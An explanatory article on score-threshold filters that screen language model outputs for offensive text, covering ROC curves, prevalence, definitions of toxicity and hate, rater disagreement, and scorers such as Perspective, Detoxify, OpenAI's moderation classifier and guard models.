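# Filtering offensive text from language model outputs with score thresholds

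## What an offensiveness filter does

An offensiveness filter is software that checks a language model's output before anyone reads it and holds back the parts likely to insult or demean people. Language models learn from very large collections of web text, some of it abusive, and they can produce abuse even when the request was harmless. Companies that sell access to these models therefore offer filters alongside them. A common design gives each piece of text an offensiveness score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags every piece whose score reaches a fixed threshold.

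### The four steps

The filter first divides the model's output into statements, each of which can be a sentence, a passage or the whole response. A scorer then gives each statement one score. The scorer may be a list of banned words, a classifier (a program trained on examples that people have labeled) or another language model. The filter flags any statement that scores at or above the threshold. The application can then delete the flagged text, replace it, send it to a human reviewer or simply keep a record of it.

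Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for filters that cloud customers can apply to Gemini language models, includes an example of a blocked response and its scores. The filter scored the response for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It gave dangerous content a probability of 0.954 and no other category a probability above 0.23. Because 0.954 fell in the "high" band, the filter blocked the response and removed its text. The customer's application received an empty field, a reason code and the scores, and the model received no feedback.

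That response also included a second number for dangerous content, a severity of 0.434, because a score can express either how likely the text is to be bad or how bad it is. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to a separate interface for developers, illustrates the difference with "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while the second describes something worse. That interface blocks text based only on its likelihood of being unsafe.

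Vendors differ most on the fourth step. OpenAI's moderation service returns a flag and scores in thirteen categories, but the model still generates its text, and the customer's application has to check the result before showing anything to a user. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with. Microsoft sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default filters anything at medium or above, both in users' prompts and in the model's replies. When its filter removes part of a reply, Microsoft returns a code indicating the removal and leaves the developer to decide how to handle the possibly incomplete answer.

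### Six statements and three thresholds

Suppose a filter has scored six sentences, and a careful human reader has judged whether each one is offensive, meaning that it insults or demeans somebody. The sentences and scores are invented.

| Statement | Score | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot, and the whole office knows it." | 0.94 | offensive |
| "People from that village are too lazy to hold a job." | 0.78 | offensive |
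| "That was a damn good film." | 0.74 | acceptable |
| "This plan is stupid and will waste our money." | 0.58 | acceptable |
| "That was almost clever, for someone like you." | 0.55 | offensive |
| "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." | 0.03 | acceptable |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags all three offensive sentences, but also the praise for the film and the complaint about the plan. It lets through only the library's opening hours. At 0.7, it also lets through the complaint and the put-down about being almost clever. At 0.9, it flags only the first sentence.

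Three rates describe a filter's results. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable statements that the filter flags. Recall is the share of offensive statements that it flags. The offensive statements it doesn't flag are called misses. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are offensive.

| Threshold | Statements flagged | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
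| 0.5 | 5 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Raising the threshold can remove flags from statements but never add them. The false positive rate and recall therefore each fall or stay the same, and withholding fewer harmless sentences generally means missing more insults. No threshold classifies all six sentences correctly, because the harmless sentences about the film and the plan both scored higher than the put-down, and only a better scorer could fix that. Precision usually rises with the threshold, but in this example, moving from 0.5 to 0.57 lowers it from 60% to 50%, because the put-down is no longer flagged while both false positives still are.

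Each threshold gives the filter one false positive rate and one recall, which together are called its operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points for all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where the threshold is 0 and the filter flags everything. Random scores would roughly trace the diagonal between those corners, while a perfect scorer's curve would pass through the top left. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen offensive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Here the offensive statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.78.

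The curve also shows where a threshold blocks harmless text without catching any more offensive text. At 0.75, this filter would still catch two of the three offensive sentences and would let the sentence about the film through. Choosing 0.7 because it is a round number would add a false positive and catch no more offensive sentences.

The ROC curve doesn't show prevalence, the share of all statements that are offensive before filtering. Prevalence is 50% in the example, but in real text it is often tiny. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. The best scorers they tried ranked hate fairly well, placing about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. With a threshold at that point, a filter run on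 100,000 tweets would flag 3,200, including about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. Its false positive rate would be only about 3%, but its precision would be under 5%.

This is a rough calculation from averages across eight languages, and it uses tweets, not chatbot replies. But the same thing happens wherever offensive text is rare, because a small share of the many acceptable texts outnumbers a large share of the few offensive ones. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. They also asked GPT-5.1, a large language model, for a plain verdict on each tweet, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. They recommend using the scores to decide what human reviewers look at first, which is a choice about the fourth step, not the threshold.

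### Offensive, toxic, hateful and harmful

All these rates depend on the human labels, which depend on how the reader defines "offensive". If the reader in the example had counted swearing as offensive, "That was a damn good film" would have been labeled offensive. The same filter, still at 0.7, would then have no false positives, recall of three in four and perfect precision.

Researchers use "offensive" as an umbrella term. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021)

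, a review of the field, collects definitions that turn on strong impoliteness, rudeness and possible profanity. "Abusive" is narrower, because it implies intent.

The term "toxic" became common because of Perspective API, a free service that scores text. Its developer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) instead applies the word to vulgar or profane language, whether or not it abuses anyone. The remark about the film is toxic by that definition but probably not by Jigsaw's. Some datasets barely define the term. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) describes one whose raters, the people who label the text, had to pick out comments they personally found toxic, without a strict definition.

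*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson et al., 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. OpenAI limits the category to listed characteristics such as race, religion and disability, so it classes hateful remarks about chess players as harassment instead.

"Harmful" is the broadest of the four words and concerns what the text might lead to. OpenAI's categories include advice on committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. Such advice can be polite, so a scorer trained to recognize rudeness can't be expected to give it a high score.

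A filter built to detect one of these things detects the others poorly, with errors in both directions. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary and asked raters to sort them. By majority vote, the raters labeled only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hateful. In *THOS* (2023), a dataset of labeled tweets, about 55% of the hateful tweets contained no offensive language, so a filter looking for rude words would have missed them.

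Trained classifiers narrow the gap but don't close it. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but only 0.44 and 0.61 for hate speech. Nine years later, Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful. Adjusting the threshold also doesn't make a scorer work well for a purpose it wasn't built for. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) at any threshold was 0.33.

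### Filtering the output, training the model, cleaning the data

A filter acts on text that already exists. Google describes its filters as a barrier that prevents harmful output but does not "directly influence the model's behavior." The model behind the filter will still produce the same insult if it receives the same prompt again. Developers can also try to change the model or its training text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats these as separate families of methods, alongside another that steers the model's choice of words during generation.

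*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by having it continue innocuous sentence openings 25 times each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Further training on non-toxic web text cut that to 23%, while blocking a list of profanities and slurs cut it only to 43%. These models are old, and Perspective was used both to label the "non-toxic" training text and to score the results, but the experiment shows why developers came to prefer training over word lists and why they still needed filters after training.

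Developers have since relied much more on training. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the model's "inherent safety," while Microsoft filters by default.

Developers can also use scores and thresholds to clean the training data, by scoring the documents and dropping the flagged ones before training begins. Mistakes at this stage are harder to undo, because the model never learns from a kind of writing that the filter wrongly discards, and putting it back means training again. When an output filter wrongly withholds a reply, the operator can move the threshold the same day.

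### From comment sections to chatbots

The score-and-threshold filter developed in the comment sections of news sites. Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017, when online abuse was drawing public attention. Later that year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Around 2020 researchers began using it to score machine-written text, with Gehman and colleagues among the first to do so at scale. It became the standard measure of how offensive a language model was. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data.

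In 2023 developers began adding guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a content policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for example, take the definition of forbidden content as written instructions at the time of use. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. It explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying the scorer after the service ends.

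## Trained classifiers and the human ratings behind them

The simplest scorer is a list of banned words. Trained classifiers have largely replaced such lists, and the meaning of their scores depends on how people labeled the training texts.

### Word lists

The simplest word list gives a statement a score of 1 if it contains any listed word and 0 if it doesn't, so every threshold above 0 gives the same result. Other versions give each word a weight, say 0.3 for "damn" and 0.9 for a racial slur, and use the highest weight in the statement as its score. A word list needs no training data, and anyone can look up why it flagged a statement.

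Matching words against a list doesn't account for how a writer uses them. A reply that quotes a politician's slur to condemn it gets the same score as the politician's remark. A list that includes "queer" will flag "I'm queer and happy about it," which uses the word as a reclaimed slur, a former term of abuse that members of the group now use for themselves.

Lists also miss insults made of ordinary words. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) call these implicitly offensive in *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments. One of their examples is "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection." No word in it belongs on a list, and adding "lesbian" would flag many harmless sentences. Writers who know about the list can also evade it by misspelling words, as in "d3ath."

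Word lists affect trained classifiers too, because researchers have often used them to find training examples. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, collected only tweets that contained terms from a hate speech vocabulary. Hada and colleagues point out that keyword searches produce datasets with plenty of swearing and few veiled insults. Such searches can also introduce accidental patterns. In one dataset collected this way, words like "announcer" and "sport" appeared very often in the offensive tweets, so a classifier trained on it could learn to rate talk about sports as more likely to be offensive.

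### From labeled text to a score

Building a classifier starts with choosing texts to label. A random sample contains too little offensive text to be useful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports that only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so raters would have to read about 5,900 prompts to find one. Developers therefore use keywords or an earlier version of the classifier to find texts that are more likely to be offensive.

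Several raters read each text and answer a question such as "Is this comment offensive?" The developer combines their answers into a target, the number that the classifier should learn to produce for that text. Suppose 4 of 10 raters found a comment offensive. A majority vote gives a target of 0, while an average gives 0.4.

Next, an encoder turns the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The encoder is a neural network that has usually been trained on a large amount of general text, so it gives similar vectors to passages with similar wording and meaning. The classifier can therefore recognize an insult it has never seen if the vector resembles those of insults in its training data. The vector also reflects the order and context of the words, so the classifier may be able to tell a quotation from an attack.

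The last layer multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total, z, can be any number. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 to give the score, s:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12.

During training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. For a target y and a score s, using natural logarithms, the loss is:

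L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

With a target of 0.4, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.42, a score of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a score of 0.4 gives 0.673, the lowest possible value. The slope of the loss with respect to z is s − y, so training lowers the score when it is above 0.4 and raises it when it is below. The loss never reaches zero because no single score can match both the four raters who said yes and the six who said no.

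For a classifier with one output, training on the fraction of raters who objected gives the same average loss as training on all ten answers separately, so no useful information is lost. Training on the majority vote discards information, because when most raters did not object, the target is 0 and the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 0, just as if nobody had objected.

A score of 0.4 can also occur when the raters agree on every comment, because a classifier has to use the same weights for every text. Suppose the encoder produces nearly identical vectors for 100 comments, of which 40 offended every rater and 60 offended none. The single score that minimizes the total loss for the group is 0.4.

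### Three meanings of one number

A middling score might mean that people disagree about the text, that the text is moderately offensive, or that the classifier is uncertain. Two invented statements show how much these cases can differ. The first is "You're being a bit of an idiot," a mild insult that everybody recognizes. The second is "Another family of lanterns has moved in downstairs," where "lanterns" is a coded slur for an ethnic group that only two of ten raters know. The raters judge severity from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). The table shows those ratings divided by 4 so that every row uses the same scale.

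| What the number measures | "a bit of an idiot" | "family of lanterns" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters offended | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Severity, averaged over the offended raters | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Severity, averaged over all raters | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Classifier's confidence that most raters take offense | 0.97 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that uses the share of raters offended withholds the mild insult and shows the slur. A filter that uses severity among the offended does the reverse. Averaging severity over all raters gives the two statements almost the same score, and the filter shows both. The classifier's confidence in the last row is justified, since most raters didn't mind the slur, but it doesn't measure how badly the slur would hurt someone who understood it.

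Commercial scores are often closest to the last row. OpenAI describes each of its category scores as the model's confidence that the text contains that kind of content. It handles severity partly by adding categories, such as a separate one for hateful threats. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score for abusive language should instead reflect how much people agree, so that users can see when a case is contested. Such a score would help with a comment that splits its readers evenly, but the coded slur would still score 0.20. To catch it, an operator would also need a measure of severity and raters who know the code.

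### Measuring severity

The obvious way to measure severity is to ask raters how offensive each comment is. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had raters score comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive." Such scales are quick to use, but raters use them differently. Some avoid the ends, and two people who find a comment equally offensive may give it different scores. A rater's standard can also shift during a session, because someone who has just read several vicious comments may no longer find a moderately rude one offensive.

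Best-worst scaling avoids some of these problems by asking raters to compare comments. For Ruddit, Hada and colleagues showed each rater four comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. These two choices order five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment.

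A comment's score is the proportion of times raters chose it as most offensive minus the proportion of times they chose it as least offensive. For example, a comment chosen as most offensive in 24 of 48 ratings and as least offensive in 6 would score 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375. The scale runs from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive). The remark about the lesbian mechanic scored between 0.2 and 0.6.

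To test whether the scores were reproducible, the researchers randomly split the judgments into halves, computed scores from each half and compared them. The average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.88, so a similar group of raters would probably produce much the same ranking. However, all the raters lived in the United States, and a group's ranking can be stable even when its members disagree widely. The scores also only place a comment relative to others in the collection and don't show where offensiveness begins. Comments scoring between −0.2 and 0.2 were mostly neutral but became more doubtful toward the top of that range, so anyone using the scores in a filter has to choose a threshold.

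Item response models, which come from educational and psychological testing, try to separate the severity of the text from the habits of the person rating it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had raters label comments on ten components of hate speech, each with several ordered answers. For any two neighboring answers, k − 1 and k, the model assumes:

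log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, which the researchers want to measure. The term δ is how extreme a comment has to be to score highly on that component, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high answers, and τ is how hard it is to move from answer k − 1 to answer k. A program estimates all of them together from the full set of ratings.

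If a comment has θ = 1, the component has δ = 0.5 and the step has τ = 0, the right-hand side is 1.5 for a rater with α = −1. When that rater chooses one of the two answers, it will be the higher one 82% of the time. For a rater with α = 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the figure is 38%. The two raters will often disagree about this comment, but the model can account for the disagreement by their different standards and still give the comment a single value.

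The program can estimate raters' standards only if the raters label some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 people label 50,070 comments. Each person labeled 26, including six from a shared reference set. The resulting scale runs from supportive speech through neutral remarks, bias, hostility and dehumanization to calls for genocide. Its reliability was 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of severity.

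They then trained neural networks to predict the scale from text. A network that predicted the ten components and converted them into a score reached a correlation of 0.843 with the scale, and one that predicted the score directly reached 0.839. Predicting the components makes it easier to see what led to a high score, though it hardly improves accuracy. Perspective's toxicity score had a correlation of only 0.655 with the same scale. Its score for attacks on identity, which sounds closer to hate speech, had a lower correlation of 0.423.

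### How much raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, but much of it comes from raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two US studies that measured both raters' beliefs and their ratings. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group, and five were in African American English. The participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, tradition and free speech.

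The strongest pattern was that participants who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Participants who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found these posts more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. The participants' own race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59.

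Participants' strictness depended on the type of post. Those with more traditional values tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.21) and the swearing more offensive (0.25). Conservative participants showed the same pattern. The item response model above gives each rater a single value for reluctance, so it can't describe someone who is strict about swearing and lenient about racism.

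In the second study, which was more like ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people assigned to each post. Beliefs and ratings were linked in the same direction as in the first study, but more weakly. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and Sap and colleagues call this part of the work a pilot.

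People also disagree about whether chatbot replies are safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 American raters of varied age and ethnicity to each judge all 350 conversations in one set, then excluded 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each answered 16 questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. About 60% of all verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

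Safety specialists judged the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A filter trained on the majority vote would therefore be much more permissive than one trained on the specialists' labels, even with the same texts, encoder and threshold.

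The DICES raters judged safety in general, which is broader than offensiveness. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an item from a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States. The chatbot's last reply is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether it was unsafe for any reason, including violence, stereotypes and false claims. The breadth of that question probably explains some of the disagreement in DICES.

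D3CODE is the widest comparison across countries. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of 4,554 English comments. Agreement was very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 among raters from different regions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers chose many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher. Still, people disagreed with others from their own region almost as much as with people from other regions, so region explains only a small part of the variation.

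Regional differences can still change a comment's label. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Based on the combined ratings, it counted as offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but acceptable in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people.

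D3CODE also let raters say that they didn't understand a comment. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of comments, and raters in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia for about 2%. Most datasets don't offer this option, so a rater who misses a coded insult has to call it acceptable, and the developer can't distinguish that answer from the answer of someone who understood the insult and didn't mind.

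### One average or many raters

Averaging ratings is practical because a filter has to make one decision about each statement, and one score is enough for that. Averaging also cancels some of the accidental errors that tired or careless raters make, and it works with small budgets. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labeling projects use only three to five raters per item, and those raters often label too few texts for a program to learn their individual standards.

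A developer may also have good reason to treat disagreement between raters as a mistake. OpenAI wanted labels that recorded whether a text broke its written policy, regardless of how the rater felt about it, so when two raters gave opposite answers, one of them had to be wrong. Markov and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and revised the wording when outside raters and internal auditors disagreed. Sap and colleagues instead asked people for their own perceptions, so raters could disagree and still answer honestly and correctly.

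Small groups of raters give rough averages. If 40% of a large population would find a comment offensive, the majority of a random group will find it offensive about 32% of the time with five people and about 2% of the time with 100. A classifier trained on majority votes from groups of five learns from many labels that a different five people would have reversed. Training on the fraction of raters who found each comment offensive loses less information, but with five raters that fraction will still typically be off by about 0.2.

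The more serious objection is that the average depends on who was in the group and hides the views of small minorities. Sap and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no labels combined by majority vote are inadequate for this task. They suggest modeling how judgments vary between people, and they want systems to explain what a post implies as well as score it. In the coded slur example, the two raters who knew the word had the most relevant information, but the majority outvoted them.

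One alternative is to use a single encoder with a separate final layer for each rater. The classifier then predicts how each rater would judge a new text, and training on all the raters' judgments improves the shared encoder. Aroyo and colleagues cite 2022 work by Davani and others that found this design improved hate speech detection. Other researchers have tuned classifiers to individual users or let an operator choose a "jury" of simulated raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicts the disagreement itself.

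These designs still have to produce one decision. The operator can average the predicted judgments, take the highest, or flag a statement when at least a fifth of the simulated raters object. The last rule would catch the coded slur, but also every statement that a fifth of the raters object to for other reasons. The advantage is that the operator can choose the rule openly and change it without collecting new labels, whereas an ordinary classifier has the choice built into its training targets.

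Modeling groups of raters is harder to justify than modeling individuals. In D3CODE, people from the same region agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders, so a simulated "Western European rater" would represent few actual Western Europeans. Davani and colleagues also warn that a group's greater tendency to take offense doesn't by itself mean that moderation policy should differ for that group. Detailed records about raters also create a privacy risk, since they can reveal the beliefs and identities of people paid a few dollars for the work. For most filters, the sensible minimum is to keep every rater's answer and train on the fraction who gave each answer, which takes almost no extra work and still allows the other approaches later.

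### Perspective API and Detoxify

Perspective's scores depend on labels that outsiders can't inspect. The service grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, and came to cover 18 languages, with 38 million training records. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, list eight scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat, profanity, sexually explicit content and flirtation. They describe the scorer as a multilingual version of BERT, a widely used encoder from Google, that Jigsaw distilled into smaller networks for individual languages. Distillation trains a small, fast network to imitate a large one.

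Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for raters allowed the label if either condition held. The classifier learned from ratings made under these looser instructions. If a friend writes "Your new haircut is hideous," the comment is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so a rater could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

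The second condition, that a comment is likely to make people leave, was doubtful from the start. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some readers apparently stay for the arguments. The likelihood of leaving depends on the reader, and Perspective usually received only a short piece of text, with no information about who wrote it, who received it or what came before. It scored only the first 501 characters, a limit the documentation didn't mention.

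Park and Rudzicz report an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its test sets. This is excellent, but it mainly shows that the classifier could reproduce labels like those it was trained on. It did far worse in the incivility test mentioned earlier, which used a different definition. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw hadn't documented who the raters were. Researchers could measure the classifier's errors, including its tendency to flag some dialects more than others, but they couldn't trace those errors to the raters, the instructions or the choice of texts.

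The closure will make that permanent unless Jigsaw publishes more. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for requesting access or higher usage limits. Once the service stops, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or rerun old studies that used it. Hartmann and colleagues built an archive of scores and record identifiers, but it doesn't include the texts. Users have to retrieve those from the original datasets, and some of the posts may have disappeared. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and rating guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it.

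Detoxify, a free software library from the company Unitary that users can run on their own computers, uses some of Perspective's labels. Its three classifiers come from three public competitions that Jigsaw organized between 2018 and 2020, according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* The "original" model uses BERT and was trained on the first competition's comments. The "unbiased" model uses RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type, and was trained on data that also records which identity groups a comment mentions. The "multilingual" model comes from a competition that challenged developers to build a scorer for several languages from English training data.

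Unitary reports an average area under the ROC curve of 0.986 for the original model and a score of 0.937 for the unbiased one. The two figures can't be compared because each competition had its own test data and scoring method. Detoxify solves the problem of access, since users can keep one version indefinitely, but its labels follow Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, so the problem of what the scores mean remains. Unitary also warns in the documentation that Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author," a weakness it shares with word lists.

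### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI wrote a policy first and based its labels on it. Markov and colleagues divided undesired text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for severity. They also explicitly told raters to accept text that word lists wrongly flag, such as neutral mentions of a group and hateful statements quoted in order to comment on them.

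The classifier was a small GPT model that had first been trained to predict text. The developers replaced its final layer with eight small networks, each producing its own score. Five scored the main categories, and three scored the most severe kinds of sexual content, hate and violence. Separate networks worked better than a single network with eight outputs because learning one category interfered less with learning the others.

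To find rare examples, the developers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the next texts to label. They chose some texts from OpenAI's traffic at random, some with high scores and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They labeled these texts, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample.

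The rarity of undesired text also made it hard to check the raters. If almost every text is acceptable, a rater who accepts everything will agree with an auditor nearly every time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore looked separately at ten texts that raters had labeled undesired, which exposed false alarms, and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5, which exposed misses. The team also trained one classifier on each half of the data and had it score the other half. Texts whose scores contradicted their labels became candidates for relabeling.

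A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from accurate labels if the training examples are unbalanced. An early version of OpenAI's classifier scored the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained it were hateful. The developers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with both identity groups and objects, so that the classifier would give a high score only when a group and an insult appeared together. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the average precision for hate (the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1) from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labeled texts from OpenAI's own traffic, the kind of text the classifier would have to score, then raised it to 0.843.

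The comparison between OpenAI's classifier and Perspective shows how much the labels matter, since each did better on labels that followed its own definitions. On OpenAI's public test set, OpenAI's classifier had an average precision of 0.797 for hate, against 0.691 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective led by 0.977 to 0.930, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of Jigsaw's training data. On two outside collections of hate speech, OpenAI's classifier led by 0.647 to 0.596 and 0.905 to 0.875.

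OpenAI replaced this classifier in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o, a much larger model that handles text and images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better results in 98% of the 40 languages tested. This improvement is important because only about 5% of the earlier training data was in languages other than English. The new version also added categories for advice on wrongdoing.

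OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the 2024 model's average precision on the public test set released with the 2022 work. The model scores 0.832 for harassment, up from 0.619, and 0.790 for hate, essentially the same as the small classifier's 0.797. The category definitions have changed somewhat since 2022, so the comparison is approximate, but a far larger encoder evidently did little to improve detection of English hate speech on this test.

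## Language models as scorers

A trained classifier applies the definition of offensiveness used to label its training data, so changing the definition means collecting new labels and training again. Guard models are language models, and many can instead take the definition as part of their input. Because they produce words, a filter needs a way to turn their output into a score.

### From a verdict to a score

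The usual method reads the model's probabilities for its possible verdicts. The filter's software first assembles a prompt from the policy, the statement and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe." The model reads the prompt and assigns a number called a logit to every token it knows, a token being a word or a piece of one. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. The software picks out the logits for "safe" and "unsafe," ignores all the others and converts the two into probabilities that add up to 1:

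s = e^(u) / (e^(u) + e^(v))

The score is s = e^u / (e^u + e^v), where u is the logit for "unsafe" and v is the logit for "safe." Suppose the statement is "That was almost clever, for someone like you," and the model assigns a logit of 1.2 to "unsafe" and 2.0 to "safe." The score is then 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39), or 0.31, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the put-down through.

The formula is the sigmoid function again, applied to the difference u − v, so logits of 12.0 and 11.2 would also give 0.31. The score doesn't show how much probability the model gave to other words. If "safe" had a probability of 2% and "unsafe" 1%, the score would be 0.33, even though the model was almost certainly about to write something else. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, avoided this problem by starting the model's answer themselves, with a fragment of structured text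 that left only the label to fill in. The two labels then usually received nearly all the probability.

Some models have more than two labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label text "safe," "controversial" or "unsafe." *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) derives two scores from these labels for its comparison of guard models. If the labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the strict score adds the probabilities of "controversial" and "unsafe" to get 0.5, while the loose score counts only "unsafe" and is 0.2.

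### Ratings, heads and probes

An operator can also ask the model to write a rating, such as 85 out of 100. This works even with commercial models that don't reveal their logits, and anyone can read the result. But the model may give many statements the same rating. Suppose 30 of 1,000 acceptable statements get the top rating of 100. A threshold of 100 then has a false positive rate of 3%, and any stricter threshold flags nothing. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, recall is zero, no matter how many offensive statements also scored 100.

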